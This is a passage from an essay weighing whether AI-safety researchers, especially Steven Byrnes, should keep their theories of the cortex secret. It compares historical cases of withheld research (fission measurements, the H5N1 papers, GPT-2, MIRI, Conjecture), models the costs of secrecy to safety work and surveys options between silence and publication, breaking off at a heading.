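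The Columbia physicists had found the same thing independently. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on March 16, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller then argued for keeping the results secret. Fermi believed publication was basic to scientific morality, but he went along with the majority and asked the journal to wait.

On March 31 Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a proposal to Paris. Physicists would still send papers to journals to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Leading British physicists promised support, a group in Washington agreed, and Niels Bohr went along although he doubted that anyone could keep the secret.

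Joliot-Curie refused. He and his two collaborators replied that the proposal was reasonable but came too late, because an American news service had already reported that the Washington group had seen neutrons from uranium. Szilard explained that these were harmless delayed neutrons, released seconds after the atoms split, but Joliot-Curie still wanted to publish. Weart gives other reasons for the refusal. Joliot-Curie believed in open science. His group expected nuclear power long before nuclear weapons, and might have had trouble raising money for it if others published first. The French also doubted that everyone would keep to a pact proposed, as far as they knew, by two refugees on the fringes of the Columbia group. They might have taken it more seriously if Fermi or Bohr had written to them.

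The Columbia physicists had held back their papers for only a few weeks when they told the journal to print them. On April 22 the French published an estimate that each fission releases three to four neutrons. The true number is about 2.5, but the estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and official research began in both countries. Publication continued freely for about another year, although physicists voluntarily withheld a few papers, according to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), the official American report on the bomb.

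One of those papers was Szilard's own, a set of calculations for a nuclear reactor that he finished in February 1940. In late May Louis Turner of Princeton sent him another. Turner suggested that a reactor could turn the common form of uranium into a new element, later named plutonium, that would also undergo fission. He thought the idea was too speculative to do harm, but Szilard persuaded him to delay publication. Within weeks two Berkeley physicists, Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, published the first step of Turner's process, because they hadn't seen its connection with fission. The German physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker proposed a similar route to a bomb in a secret report that July, so withholding Turner's paper probably didn't delay German researchers much.

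Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, found a better way to withhold results. In June 1940, as chairman of a subcommittee at the National Research Council, he asked journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. His group approved harmless papers for publication and showed sensitive ones only to a limited number of researchers. He promised authors that they would eventually get public credit, with the original dates. Within a few weeks, this voluntary system controlled all American publication on fission.

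Breit needed a few editors to cooperate, whereas Szilard had needed every laboratory to agree. The war had also changed people's minds. Germany was defeating France, and Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit he would have opposed any such procedure six months earlier.

### The graphite measurement

Weart writes that publishing one American measurement might "conceivably" have changed the course of the war. A reactor running on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. In the spring of 1940, Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that carbon, in the form of graphite, absorbs very few. When Szilard suggested keeping the measurement secret, Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, asked him to comply. German scientists later concluded that carbon absorbs too many neutrons and turned to heavy water,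 which they never had enough of.

Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, dispute this story. Scientists on both sides estimated absorption from how far neutrons spread through graphite:

σₐ = 1 ÷ (3 × *N*² × σₛ × *L*²).

Here σₐ measures how readily an atom absorbs a neutron and σₛ how readily it deflects one. *N* is the number of atoms in a given volume, and *L* is the diffusion length, a measure of how far neutrons travel before an atom absorbs them. Physicists express σₐ and σₛ as areas, as if each atom were a target, and a millibarn is a very small unit of area.

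In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen measured a neutron diffusion length of 36 centimeters in graphite from Siemens, which gave an absorption cross section of 9.2 millibarns. They burned some of the graphite, found that impurities in the ash accounted for 1.7 millibarns, and concluded that the figure for pure carbon was about 7.5, give or take 1. A colleague had calculated that a reactor could not work above 7.8 millibarns, so Bothe judged graphite unsuitable.

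Park and colleagues calculate that the correct figure for carbon was about 3.15. Part of Bothe's error came from using too low a value for σₛ, as the Americans also did. Most of the error came from boron, which strongly absorbs neutrons. Bothe missed the boron because much of it had escaped as gas when he burned the graphite. Fermi had the same problem with American graphite that month, and Szilard guessed the reason.

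Fermi and Anderson withheld a value of 3.0 millibarns. Park and colleagues think it was nearly right only because of errors in the experiment, and when American scientists repeated the measurement in 1942, they got 4.9. If Bothe had read Fermi and Anderson's value in a journal, he would have had good reason to suspect his sample. But Werner Heisenberg had already predicted the same value in 1939, and another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, found the boron in April 1941. The German army knew about the impurities when it reviewed the program in February 1942, but it rejected graphite because it thought making a purer kind was impractical.

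The Americans succeeded largely because they found an unusually clean petroleum coke, the raw material for graphite, in Pennsylvania. Siemens had used imported American petroleum coke until the supply stopped in January 1940, before Fermi and Anderson had a result to withhold. A reactor built with the graphite Siemens could supply would have been impractically large.

Weart's claim could still be partly right. As *The Beginning of the Nuclear Age* (2020) points out, Fermi's group guessed that purer graphite would give better results, and a published American figure might have encouraged German scientists to make the same guess sooner, though they would still have needed the coke. The secrecy may also have slowed friendly countries, because British scientists and the French scientists who had fled to Britain also thought carbon was an unlikely choice.

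### Bird flu, 2011 to 2012

Biologists faced a similar decision in 2011. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had each altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for people. NTI's *Between Publishing and Perishing* notes that the two projects were independent. In December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an expert panel that advises the US government, recommended that *Science* and *Nature* leave the methods and other details out of the published papers. According to the NIH, the board feared that someone could use those details to repeat the experiments and do harm.

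The request was not binding. CIDRAP's *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* reports that Fouchier's group "grudgingly agreed" to revise its paper. The editor of *Science*, Bruce Alberts, said his journal's response would depend on whether the government wrote a plan for giving the omitted details to scientists who needed them to protect public health. He argued that knowledge of the virus could help people develop treatments faster.

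Fouchier had already outlined the work at a conference in Malta that September. The board also learned of more H5N1 studies close to publication, according to Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire* (2012). On January 20, 2012, 39 flu researchers called for a 60-day pause in such experiments, according to Science Chronicle (2016). The pause lasted about a year.

The board reversed itself long before the pause ended. In late March, after receiving revised versions of the papers, it voted unanimously in favor of publishing Kawaoka's in full, and 12 to 6 in favor of publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after further review and revision (NSABB, *Findings and Recommendations*, 2012). The government agreed in April that both should appear in full, and both were published by the end of June.

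The board's request kept the details out of print for about six months, and everyone complied until the board changed its mind. The request had a better chance than Szilard's because the board had to persuade only two groups and two journals. But it came after the experiments were finished and other scientists had heard about them. In Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*, a virologist from another panel that had considered such research earlier recalled that concerns about misuse "didn't really surface" then.

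### GPT-2, 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write fairly convincing paragraphs. The company feared people would use it to produce spam and disinformation, so it withheld the full model, which had about 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and released a version with 124 million. Some AI researchers considered this a smart precaution and others a publicity stunt, according to MIT Technology Review. In May OpenAI adopted a "staged release," putting out larger versions one at a time. By August it had released a version with 774 million parameters, and OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* said that evidence of misuse could still change its plans for the full model.

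Before OpenAI released the full model, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues at Brown University built their own version and put it online for anyone to use. They described the work in *OpenGPT-2* and pointed out that delaying a release works only if the model is hard to copy. OpenAI released the original in November, nine months after the announcement. By then other groups had published even larger models. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* explained that the company had kept to its schedule anyway to give AI developers an example of a complete staged release.

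OpenAI withheld the trained model but explained its method in a paper, so other groups needed only computing power, text and some engineering skill to reproduce it. The delay gave OpenAI and its partners time to study misuse and to build a detector that recognized GPT-2's writing about 95% of the time. The feared surge in spam had not appeared by the time OpenAI released the full model. That could mean the danger was exaggerated, spammers had cheaper methods, or the models weren't yet good enough. Anyone can now download far more capable models for free.

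### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, from 2018

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, withheld material much more like Byrnes's. It already knew the history of fission, since its *New report* (2015) had summarized a study of Szilard. According to that summary, Szilard's secret patent didn't keep the technology secret or interest the military, but he did get physicists to withhold many sensitive results.

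In November 2018 MIRI made most of its research "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the organization unless someone decided to release them, usually because of a specific safety benefit. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called this the most extreme reaction yet to concerns about misuse, in a field where people routinely posted papers online.

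MIRI wanted to clear up basic confusions about what it means to aim an AI at a goal. In *2018 Update*, its director, Nate Soares (2018), described two kinds of results this work might produce. They might resemble interval arithmetic, which tracks rounding errors but makes nothing faster, in which case MIRI should share them widely. Or they might resemble probability theory, which can't recognize a cat in a photograph but helped people invent the programs that do. Soares thought it was very hard to tell in advance which kind an idea would lead to, so he favored delaying sharing results, possibly for a long time.

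Soares wanted secrecy to help researchers think, as well as to keep ideas from builders. Researchers, including Soares himself, had noticed that they avoided whole lines of thought in case these turned out to be dangerous. They thought more freely in meetings where everyone knew that nothing would get out. Soares expected the policy to make it substantially harder to recruit, raise money and get criticism from outsiders, but believed that it would speed up the research overall.

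In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the main research program covered by the policy had "largely failed", because its leaders no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. He didn't know whether to blame the way they had carried it out, the difficulty of the subject or the theory itself. He didn't blame secrecy, and we can't know whether openness would have saved the program.

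Thomas Kwa, who worked on a later MIRI project from 2022 to 2023, was more critical in a conversation titled *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023). Kwa said that Soares kept most of his detailed ideas even from the project's members, because they were close to insights about making AI more capable. The members needed his approval to pass on anything he did tell them, and found it hard to separate his ideas from their own, so they were reluctant to share anything. Eventually an outside researcher pointed out so many problems that Kwa would have left earlier if he had heard them sooner. Kwa thought the team had been "overly cautious", especially since it was stuck and had no breakthrough to protect.

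According to *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI now puts policy and public communication ahead of research, and wants governments to agree to halt progress toward AI smarter than humans.

The policy may have kept correct ideas from companies for years, or it may have kept only mistaken ones from them. Outsiders can't tell which without seeing the ideas, and the same will be true of Byrnes's ideas as long as he keeps them to himself.

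### Conjecture's rules, 2022

*Information Hazard Policy* (2022) sets out a procedure for keeping secrets at Conjecture, the AI company where Beren Millidge worked. Conjecture expected its safety research to turn up ways of making AI more capable. Some of its staff had also found such information difficult to handle at EleutherAI, an open online research group. Byrnes was among those who commented on the policy.

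The policy made every project secret, private or public. Only named individuals could know about a secret project, and only selected groups about a private one. The company could dismiss anyone who deliberately leaked. It justified the strict limits with a calculation. If each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 do is

0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21.

Even if each person is 99% reliable, the chance is only 74%.

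Conjecture's policy required the consent of everyone on a private project, and of a strong majority of trusted outsiders, to make the project public. Making a secret project private also required everyone's consent, and a reader pointed out that this made a secret harder to release as more people learned it. Another reader asked Conjecture to report on the policy after six months, but recognized that it might not be able to without leaking something. No report seems to have appeared, so it is unclear whether the policy delayed anything.

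### How the cortex compares

| What people withheld | Who could find it | Agreement to stay silent | Cost of finding it again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutron measurements, 1939 | A few laboratories | Collapsed after one refusal | Low for a well-equipped laboratory |
| The carbon measurement, 1940 | A few laboratories | Held, with editors' help | Several tons of pure graphite |
| H5N1 methods and mutations | Two groups, with others close behind | Held for about six months | A secure laboratory and months of work |
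| The full GPT-2 model | Many AI groups | None | Computing power and engineering |
| MIRI's early theories | Unknown | Within one organization | Unknown |
| Ideas about the cortex | Perhaps hundreds of people | None known beyond two colleagues | Mostly thought and small experiments, if Byrnes is right |

These cases can't show how often restraint works. People remember them because they led to a public argument or were connected to a war and, as with multiple discovery, the record leaves out ideas that stayed secret. The cases also differ in too many ways to isolate a cause. Breit was helped by a war, cooperative editors and a promise of later credit, and nobody can say whether he would have succeeded if any one of these had been missing. But they do show that one refusal can end an agreement, and that a small group can sometimes control what a whole field publishes.

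Most of the conditions that helped Breit are missing in research on cortical learning. Only a few laboratories could measure neutrons from fission or handle tons of graphite, and nearly all important American physics papers went through one editor. By contrast, anyone can work on a theory of the cortex and post it online. Many leading researchers want more people to do so, and they have no enemy that would make them feel a duty to stay silent. Joliot-Curie was skeptical of a request from two refugees at a famous university. A neuroscientist would have even less reason to accept one from two people outside the mainstream of the field, particularly if they couldn't explain the danger.

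Physicists could use the French neutron count as soon as they read it, because it was a measurement and they already knew why it mattered. A theory of the cortex would be a conjecture, so readers would first have to be persuaded of it. Szilard also knew which numbers were sensitive because he had a theory of chain reactions. Nobody has a comparable guide to the cortex, so a researcher could withhold a harmless mistake and publish the idea others were missing, much as McMillan and Abelson published theirs.

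Turner's paper is the closest parallel to withholding an idea about the cortex. It was a correct speculation that needed no new experiment, its author thought it harmless, and a more worried colleague recognized its importance. Although the paper was held back, other people published part of it within weeks, and a German physicist had a similar idea within about two months. Fission was a new and crowded subject in 1940, so an idea about the cortex might stay undiscovered for much longer. But if several people are already close to the idea, withholding it may delay its discovery by only weeks.

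## What silence costs the safety work, and the options in between

A delay of even a few weeks would be worth having if silence didn't hinder safety work. But the people who withhold ideas about the cortex are also trying to make brain-like AGI safe, partly by publishing their work, finding out where it is wrong and persuading others to join in.

Beren Millidge (2023), in *Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes*, gives the fullest account of the harm secrecy can do. Millidge came into AI safety convinced that people should keep hazardous ideas to themselves, and changed his mind after seeing how this worked in practice. He says that someone who found a way to train AI a hundred times faster should still generally not share it, but he objects to people treating ordinary, untested ideas the same way.

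### Errors that nobody corrects

Someone who keeps an idea private can't learn from readers that it is old or wrong. Millidge has often heard people say they had an idea that might greatly advance AI. When they eventually described it, he recognized something that had been in the machine-learning literature for years, with mixed results. He thinks they hadn't checked because a person who doesn't intend to use an idea has little reason to spend days looking for earlier versions of it. An idea may also seem to be missing from the literature because several doctoral students tried it, failed, and had no way to publish the failure.

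If Byrnes is wrong about the cortex, the mistake could affect his safety proposals. One of his two plans is to plant particular desires in a system, but he doubts that they would survive as the system kept learning. Their survival depends partly on how the system forms and revises its concepts. If his private picture of that process is wrong, he might abandon a plan that would work or spend years on one that can't, and readers of the proposal wouldn't see the mistaken assumption behind it.

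Byrnes accepts part of this criticism. He has written that people get poor feedback on whether an idea is hazardous, and can judge badly for a very long time without noticing. But he thinks his situation differs from Millidge's. As he understands it, Conjecture wanted to stay ahead of everyone else in some aspects of AI capability, while his own research mostly doesn't require advances in capability. If he expects other researchers to find an idea and publish it before AGI arrives, he can work on something else until they do. If the idea is wrong, he loses little by ignoring it.

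That is a good answer for ideas he puts aside, but it works less well for beliefs he keeps using. Even if he doesn't write about how the cortex learns, his opinion on it will still affect his estimates of how soon AGI will come and how much hardware it will need.

### Claims that readers must take on trust

The hardware estimate is the clearest example. In 2025 Byrnes extended it from running a human-level AGI to training one. He guessed that a single consumer graphics card would be enough, using a thousandth of the computing power that companies were using to train language models in 2022. He referred readers to the earlier post rather than defending the guess there, and said it came largely from his opinions about exactly what the brain computes and how. His pessimism about government control of AGI depends heavily on this guess.

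A reader of *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* objected that the post compares two different kinds of arithmetic. A graphics card reaches 10¹⁴ operations per second only when it multiplies large, full grids of numbers. The brain's signals are sparse, meaning that nearly all the synapses are idle at any given moment. To see why this could matter, suppose that a card had to process every synapse a hundred times a second, whether or not it was active:

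10¹⁴ synapses × 100 updates per second = 10¹⁶ operations per second.

That is a hundred times what Byrnes allowed. He could reply that the card needn't imitate synapses, and that running the learning procedure directly might save a factor of 100, which would bring the total back to 10¹⁴. But he gave that saving without justification, so on these illustrative numbers his conclusion depends on a step that readers can't check.

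In December 2025 he added an illustration to *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*. The Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console, ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer trying to imitate it perfectly on a PC had trouble making the program keep up even at 3 gigahertz, but less exact programs had played the same games on 25-megahertz PCs, which are 120 times slower. Reductions in computation this large do happen, but the example doesn't show whether one is possible for the brain.

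The parts of the calculation that Byrnes explained have fared better, because people could see the reasoning and correct the numbers. Five people criticized drafts, and he changed his figures in response to Cannell's objections and a reader's reminder about Kim Peek.

Secrecy can also discourage the people best able to help from examining an argument. One reader of *Foom & Doom 1* had worked for a long time in a laboratory that built detailed models of the cortex, and doubted that brain-like AI would improve as suddenly as Byrnes expects. The reader thought it would be an information hazard for Byrnes to share his reasoning, so didn't ask for it, and instead asked him to consider privately whether such systems would work badly for a good while before they worked well. Byrnes answered in general terms that people would make the algorithm efficient while it was still a toy.

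Millidge warns that when people defend a claim with reasons they can't share, critics can't challenge those reasons, and a group can end up sharing a mistake. Inside an organization, a leader can avoid questions by claiming to have such reasons. Byrnes doesn't have that power over his readers, and he tells them when he isn't defending a claim. They are free to give that claim little weight, but they will do so even if it is true.

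### Newcomers, funders and neuroscientists

Millidge thinks the preference for secrecy in AI safety comes partly from a belief that a lone genius will solve the problem. In most sciences, progress comes from many people building on one another's results. Albert Einstein was a patent clerk when he made his first great discoveries, and he could not have made them if physicists had shared their theories only with professors at a few elite universities. Likewise, if machine-learning researchers had shared their advances only with people who were already experts in 2012, when the image-recognition program AlexNet appeared, they would have excluded almost everyone who has contributed since.

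Some readers of the essay offered Claude Shannon as a counterexample. He worked out the central theorems of information theory in the 1940s, apparently when nobody else was close to doing so. These readers argued that a few people can find the basic idea of a field, even if thousands are needed to apply it. Others answered that applying an idea is most of the work, and often the harder part. Both sides could be right about brain-like AGI. One person might discover the core of the learning algorithm, but making the system safe would still take many people, and they would need to understand the algorithm.

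Few such people exist to begin with. Byrnes estimates that more than 95% of those who work on AI alignment, safety and governance expect language models to lead smoothly to superintelligence. To recruit any of them, he has to convince them that a different kind of AI is coming, yet he declines to explain why he thinks language models will fall short. A student choosing a research topic, or a foundation choosing between grants, must decide without hearing what may be his best arguments. Critics of biosecurity work in the effective altruism movement say that a similar lack of open discussion leads junior people there to defer to senior ones without fully understanding their reasons.

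Byrnes can reply that nobody needs to know the cortical algorithm to see the case for preparing for more than one kind of AI, or to start on the problems he has listed publicly. That case is enough to justify a first grant or a student's first project, but probably not to justify moving half the field away from language models, which someone who shared Byrnes's beliefs might well want.

Neuroscientists have a different reason not to engage with Byrnes. He writes that he "desperately" hopes people trying to understand the cortex will keep failing, at least until there is a much better plan for safety. A theorist of the cortex has little to gain from talking to someone who wants them to fail and won't offer ideas in return. The blog format was also part of the obstacle. In *My AGI safety research*, Byrnes recalls hearing from several people who wanted to cite his introductory series but couldn't,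 or wouldn't, put blog posts in a bibliography. In 2025 he turned the series into a 200-page document and posted it on a preprint server, where researchers share papers before journals publish them.

### How secrecy spreads

Keeping an idea secret makes a person seem clever and responsible, and nobody can show that the idea is worthless. Millidge thinks this encourages people to call their ideas hazardous by default, even when they have no good reason to. In organizations, access to secrets becomes a mark of rank, and employees who can't discuss their projects lose their colleagues' help. He has even seen people hesitate to share public machine-learning papers.

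Rules meant to make people more careful can have a similar effect. Under one proposal, safety researchers would not have passed on what they learned from one another if *anyone* in the field thought it was hazardous. A critic objected that some people think everything is hazardous. The most nervous person would then decide for everybody, which is the unilateralist's curse in reverse.

Byrnes's view of where secrecy should stop is clearest in his argument with MadHatter, a pseudonymous writer who wanted almost no secrecy. In *My Mental Model of Infohazards*, MadHatter (2023) argued that a secret shared by two or more people will eventually get out, so the number of people who know it is stable only at zero, one or everybody. MadHatter also thought that nothing can be very dangerous once everyone knows how it works, and concluded that anyone who suspects another person knows the same dangerous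 secret has a duty to broadcast it, after first warning the government.

In the comments, Byrnes asked about an expert who finds an easy way to make new pandemic viruses with ordinary equipment, enrich uranium with car parts, or run a misaligned AGI on a consumer graphics card. MadHatter proposed telling the US Centers for Disease Control about the virus and then waiting 90 days before publishing, as people who find software flaws usually do. Byrnes answered that the agency had already been working on pandemics for decades and couldn't finish in three months, and that he would never publish the recipe. MadHatter extended the wait to "90 days, plus or minus a few decades" and later conceded that the original post had left out something important.

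In that exchange, Byrnes also strongly favored telling the public what dangerous virus research is and why they should care about it, but strongly opposed enabling millions of people to do it in their garages. This useful distinction would let him warn people about brain-like AGI as loudly as he likes. But his cases are easy because he stipulated that each recipe works, and Millidge would presumably withhold those recipes too. Someone with a conjecture about the cortex doesn't know whether it works, and in cases like this, unnecessary secrecy can grow without anyone noticing.

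### What openness about drives has brought

Byrnes's open work has found readers outside AI safety. Marblestone had suggested in 2016 that evolution equipped the brain with many specialized training signals, and in Asterisk he credits Byrnes with new insight into how the brain uses them. He suggests experiments, such as comparing the steering circuits of related species that have different social instincts and finding out which Thought Assessors each species has. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton had said he was more hopeful about AI because a baby can control its far more capable mother through her maternal instinct. Marblestone writes that Byrnes's framework could turn this "wacky-sounding idea" into a real research program.

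Marblestone also says that the theory is incomplete, both as biology and as an algorithm. He thinks that testing it without a better map of the brain would be a somewhat unfocused search, and that results would probably take more than a few years even with new research groups and large mapping projects. Byrnes received this support and criticism only because he had shared the theory.

The idea has also entered neuroscience. In *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, Chen and Macosko (2026) use the two subsystems to explain why deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem turned out to have the greatest variety of cells. Neuroscientists had expected to find it in the cortex, which has far more neurons. One of them thought the cortex might contain as many as 1,000 types.

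Chen and Macosko propose that each subsystem follows its own power law,

number of cell types = *c* × (number of neurons)ᵃ,

where *c* is a constant. In the Learning Subsystem the exponent *a* is below 1, so a region with twice as many neurons has less than twice as many types. Evolution enlarges the cortex by repeating the same units. In the Steering Subsystem *a* is above 1, and new types accumulate faster than neurons do. The reason, they suggest, is that each inborn behavior needs its own machinery. Swallowing requires dozens of head muscles to contract in the right order while the brainstem keeps track of breathing, so that food doesn't enter the airway, and hardly any of this machinery would be useful for feeling thirsty.

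Their framework also has consequences for medicine. A cell type in the brainstem may have only a few thousand members, and if a disease killed 30% of them, ordinary counting methods might miss the loss. The best-known losses of this kind, in Parkinson's and Alzheimer's disease, affect cells whose natural pigment makes them easy to see. Chen and Macosko therefore suspect that damage to the Steering Subsystem plays a larger part in such diseases than researchers have realized.

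At the end, they suggest that AI alignment is hard partly because engineers train powerful learners without anything like the brain's many opposing drives. They thank Byrnes for long discussions, for help with the writing and for inspiring the concept of the subsystems, and cite the preprint of his series.

This shows that experts find the idea useful, but it is weaker evidence that the idea is true than it may seem. Marblestone had offered Fei Chen's 2023 cell counts as support for Byrnes's theory, and Chen is now using the theory to explain counts of the same kind. The theory fits the data, but these are not two separate tests of it.

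Other readers have offered corrections and pointed out connections to earlier research. Byrnes credits not only Herd, who caught the mistake in the drafts on social drives, but also Sharmake Farah, whose patient questions in comment threads led directly to two posts. When Marblestone described the theory to Patel, a listener with a background in psychiatry and neuroscience pointed out that the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp had already traced seven emotional drives, including fear, care and play, to circuits shared by all mammals. Millidge says people who keep their ideas secret miss this kind of information about earlier work.

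### Would openness about the cortex bring as much?

Openness about the cortex would probably bring better criticism. Byrnes finds neuroscience easier than alignment, partly because so much experimental evidence already exists and partly because every question about the brain is sure to have an answer. Thousands of people know the evidence on the cortex, so they might soon catch a mistake in a published idea. When Byrnes started on the circuits behind compassion, few others were working on them, and he had to do much of the checking himself.

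It would probably do less for safety, though. Chen and Macosko explained the distribution of cell types by assuming that the cortex repeats a general-purpose learning unit, without needing to know what the unit does. Most of the work on social drives needs only the same assumption. A new theory of the cortex would also have to compete for attention with dozens of others, while an idea about drives would have far fewer competitors. The readers most likely to use the theory would be those who want to build the learner.

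The claims on which Byrnes bases his strategy are an exception. His expectations about cheap hardware, sudden progress and the limits of language models all depend partly on how he thinks the cortex works. If those expectations are wrong, he and anyone who follows him may be preparing for the wrong future. Leaving them unchecked is therefore risky, though publishing every private conjecture would be a clumsy way to check them.

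Byrnes describes a sharper version of this problem in *Foom & Doom 1*, set after someone has built a promising brain-like AI but before it becomes superintelligent. If word gets out about how the AI works, he expects "takeoff", the rise to superintelligence, to become even faster, leaving no time to do anything. But if things "stay mum", no one can publicly evaluate the risks, alignment research can't be widespread, and most ways of using AI to make society more resilient are ruled out. The only deliberate slowdown he can imagine would need excellent secrecy and one group far enough ahead to use its lead for careful testing. He thinks this would gain months at best.

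He is writing there about developers with a working system, rather than someone blogging about a conjecture. Today he can stay silent about the cortex and still encourage plenty of research on drives. But his dilemma suggests that silence will hinder safety work more as the discovery gets closer, because outsiders will then most need to know what they are supposed to test.

### How much slowing can silence justify?

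Suppose that AGI is *T* years away and that silence would postpone it by *D* years. Suppose also that silence makes safety research slower by a fraction *f*. If researchers publish everything, they complete *T* years' worth of work before AGI arrives. If they stay silent, they have more time but use it less well, and complete (1 − *f*)(*T* + *D*) years' worth. Silence pays only if

(1 − *f*)(*T* + *D*) > *T*, which means that *f* < *D* ÷ (*T* + *D*).

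Byrnes expects AGI in 5 to 25 years, so 15 years is a reasonable value for *T*. The earlier estimate of the delay, *D*, used invented inputs and came to about three days in the low case and 1.26 years in the high case.

| | Delay gained | Greatest slowing that silence can justify | Equivalent in a 2,000-hour working year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low case | about 3 days | about 0.05% | about 1 hour |
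| High case | 1.26 years | about 8% | about 4 weeks |

In the low case, almost any loss to the safety work outweighs the benefit of silence. One useful comment from a reader of a published idea could easily save more than an hour a year. In the high case, silence can be worthwhile even if it does quite serious damage.

Uncorrected errors can be put into the same terms. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a private belief about the cortex is wrong in a way that would waste a fifth of the safety work, and that readers would have caught the mistake half the time. The expected loss is

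0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.01,

or 1%. That is about twenty times the limit in the low case, but only an eighth of the limit in the high case.

The limit also depends on how far away AGI is. With a delay of 1.26 years, the limit is about 20% if AGI would otherwise arrive in 5 years and about 5% if it would arrive in 25, since the same delay adds proportionally more to a shorter wait. But the delay may be smaller if AGI is close, because many people would already be near the same ideas.

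So far this treats all safety research as if silence slowed it equally. In fact a delay gives extra time to everyone who works on AI safety, while the loss falls mainly on the few people who study brain-like AGI. If their work makes up a share *s* of all the useful safety research, the condition becomes

*f* < *D* ÷ [*s* × (*T* + *D*)].

If *s* is 5%, the limit in the low case rises from 0.05% to about 1%. In the high case it rises above 100%, so silence would be worthwhile even if it completely stopped research on brain-like AGI.

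But *s* measures usefulness, not the number of people. If brain-like AGI is the main danger, most research on language models may be of little help, and the few people who study the brain may be doing much of the useful work. Then *s* is close to 1 and the original, stricter limit applies. Because Byrnes is so sure that the danger will come from brain-like AGI, he can let silence slow his own research less than most people can, but he also has more reason than most to expect a long delay.

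### Between silence and publication

#### Trusted readers

Byrnes already shows drafts to colleagues and discusses some sensitive matters in person, so this option is partly in use. Even a few good readers can catch mistakes. If each of five readers has a 99% chance of keeping an idea private, the chance that it leaks is

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.05.

If a leak were as bad as publication, this would reduce the expected delay by only 5%. Conjecture used its category of private projects for a similar purpose.

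Choosing the readers is harder, because colleagues who share Byrnes's assumptions may also share his mistakes. The best critics of a theory of the cortex would be neuroscientists who have spent their careers looking for one, but they are also the people most likely to use it. Millidge adds that a small circle of trusted insiders would be overwhelmed with requests, and that most of the insights a field needs come from outside such a circle. A few readers can therefore catch errors, but they can't make up for what newcomers would have contributed if they had seen the idea.

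A researcher could also show a withheld idea to a language model. At the end of 2025, Byrnes was showing almost all his finished drafts to language models before publishing them, mainly to find typos, unexplained jargon and mistakes. He said that their advice was usually bad but sometimes useful, and he didn't use them to think through new research. Models have improved since then. But sending a withheld idea to a model may mean sending it to a company that builds AI, so a model running on the researcher's own computer would be safer.

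#### Delayed release

People who find flaws in software often tell the manufacturer first and the public later. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *Can knowledge hurt you?* uses this as a model for other dangerous information, but warns that the wait can't be indefinite because someone else may find the same flaw. The delay helps because the manufacturer can repair the software in the meantime. Nobody can repair the human cortex in this way, and no company is responsible for making brain-like AGI safe, so an idea about how the cortex learns would be as dangerous after a 90-day wait as before it.

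Waiting for an event would make more sense than waiting for a date. An author could release an idea once somebody else had published it, or once researchers had a reward function they trusted. Releasing it after somebody else has published gives builders almost nothing new, but it comes too late to correct the safety work that relied on the idea. Waiting for a trusted reward function keeps the idea secret until it is less dangerous, but nobody knows whether researchers will ever have one. A fixed embargo limits the damage from unnecessary secrecy, but it also limits the benefit, because withholding an idea for a year can't delay AGI by more than a year.

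#### Publishing conclusions without the mechanism

This option is closest to what Byrnes does now. He says that a powerful learning algorithm exists but not how it might work, so readers can't check the reasoning behind his warning.

He could reduce that problem without explaining any more about the cortex. For each important claim, he could say which of his reasons are public, which are private and which are guesses, and how much his estimate would change if the private ones were wrong. His hardware post nearly does this, but readers don't know whether he has a private argument for the hundredfold saving. One sentence saying whether he does would help them decide how seriously to take the claim, and would be almost no use to someone building AI.

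Predictions are another way to let readers check a conclusion. If a private theory implies that language models will still fail at some task in two years, its author can publish that prediction, and readers can see whether it comes true. The author has to choose the task carefully, because a very specific prediction might show builders what their models are missing. A failed prediction is useful too, because it gives the author reason to doubt the theory.

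#### A dated cryptographic commitment

An author can prove that they had an idea by a certain date without revealing it. They write the idea down, add a long string of random characters, and run the whole text through a cryptographic hash function, which turns any text into a short code that nobody can turn back into the text. Changing even a comma produces a completely different code. The author publishes the code and keeps the text private. Years later, the author can release the text, and anyone can run it through the same function to confirm that the codes match. The random characters stop other people from testing guesses about the text.

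Such a commitment reveals to builders only that an idea exists. It protects the author's claim to credit, which might make silence easier for an academic to accept, much as Breit's promise of original dates did for physicists in 1940. It could also help with Millidge's complaint that nobody faces consequences for calling a worthless idea dangerous, because readers could eventually see what the author had been hiding. That works only if the author promises in advance to release every text. Otherwise someone could commit to ten incompatible theories and reveal only the one that turned out to be right. But a commitment does nothing for the safety work while the idea is secret, because it brings no criticism.

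#### An outside reviewer who decides

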